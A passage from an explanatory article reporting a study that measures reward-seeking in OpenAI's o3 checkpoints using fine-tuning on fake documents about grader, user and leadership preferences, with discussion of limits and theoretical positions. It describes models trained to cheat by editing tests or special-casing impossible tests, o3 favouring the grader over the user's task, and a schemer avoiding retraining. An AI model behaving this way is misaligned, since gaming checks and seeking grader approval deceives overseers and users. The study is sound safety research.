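Nobody knows the right answer for o3 in advance, so the researchers also tested models for which training had set the answer. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users came out as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but the validation still didn't fully succeed.

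Højmark and colleagues then used two models they hadn't made themselves, which provides a more independent check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained these models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The figures are for one style choice on short Python tasks, averaged over the three opposing parties.

| Model | Gap favouring the grader, original | Gap favouring the grader, trained to cheat |
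|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than editing tests. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the gpt-oss model took to cheating more strongly than the Kimi model, which matches the larger increase. However, training on the documents changed the cheating itself. Afterwards, the gpt-oss cheater edited the tests only 2% of the time, no more than the original model. It still passed a deliberately impossible test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model, by writing a special case into its solution.

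### Other explanations for the growing gap

Later checkpoints reason for longer and mention the documents' contents more often. In the longest fifth of responses on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. The gap may therefore be larger at the late checkpoint only because that checkpoint remembers more. Højmark and colleagues compared responses of similar length and still found a larger gap at the late checkpoint. They also looked only at responses that correctly recalled a party's preference, and the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing party. Despite that high probability, this second check is limited, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on those ten sets met the condition.

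The trend also held when the researchers used percentages instead of log-odds and when they included garbled responses. They asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, in case later checkpoints found the grader's preferences easier to believe. Ratings fell slightly for every party, with no apparent advantage for the grader. Another possibility is that coding tasks bring graders to mind more readily than users or lawmakers. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so.

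The method measures only relative influence, so it can't show whether the late checkpoint responds more to the grader or less to everyone else. If users, leadership and EU law all lost influence equally, the gaps among them would stay the same while the grader's lead over them grew. A fictional EU law probably had little influence to lose, so a stronger response to the grader is the more likely explanation.

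### Limits and criticism

All the evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run of one family of models. The tasks were short, and most reported rates come from a single fine-tuned copy per condition. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the copies with the originals to check. They had to adjust the documents and training settings extensively before the method worked reliably, so failing to find reward-seeking in another model could mean only that the settings were wrong for it.

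In the comments on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the LessWrong post that announced the work, one reader points out that safety training might have made the model follow OpenAI's leadership more. The reader also thinks it odd for a company's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks, which might have weakened the leadership's influence on the model. That criticism applies less to the honesty experiment, where the leadership's supposed wishes were more believable. The reader also notes that the study examined only behaviour, not the network's internal activity.

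In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers thinks that training on fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which could detect that the information doesn't fit with the rest of what they have learned. Developers could also train models to detect such documents, and the test would then measure something else.

### What the experiment means for each position

The results support Hubinger and colleagues' central warning that good scores in training don't show what a system is pursuing. They don't establish that o3 is a mesa-optimiser in the strict sense, because a model can be sensitive to a grader's preferences without running an internal search. In its written reasoning, the late checkpoint sometimes compares options by what the grader would accept. This looks like a search, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does.

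Turner's claim that a system need not represent reward still holds, because it only denies that systems must do so, but it looks much weaker as a guide to current language models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The effects were mostly on superficial habits of style and presentation, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted by the LessWrong reader. Still, these models do represent their graders, and the o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase how much a model acts on such beliefs.

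The results don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A model that breaks a promise to finish a program is still completing the task, and it isn't tampering with its reward. The model that answered 4 comes closer, because it gave up the user's task for the grader's approval, but Højmark and colleagues chose that example for illustration. Across their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of cases, which is often enough to worry a developer but well short of "reliably".

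Mallen and Shlegeris's model fits the results most easily, partly because it allows for so many outcomes. A reward-seeker would follow the grader's preferences, and so would a schemer that wanted to avoid retraining, or a kludge that combines a habit of pleasing graders in programming tasks with other motivations elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these because its definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers approval sought for any reason. Testing the same checkpoints in ordinary conversation would help to identify a kludge. Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer would require something like the credible offer of reward for bad behaviour, but a model that suspected a trick might refuse the offer whatever it wanted.
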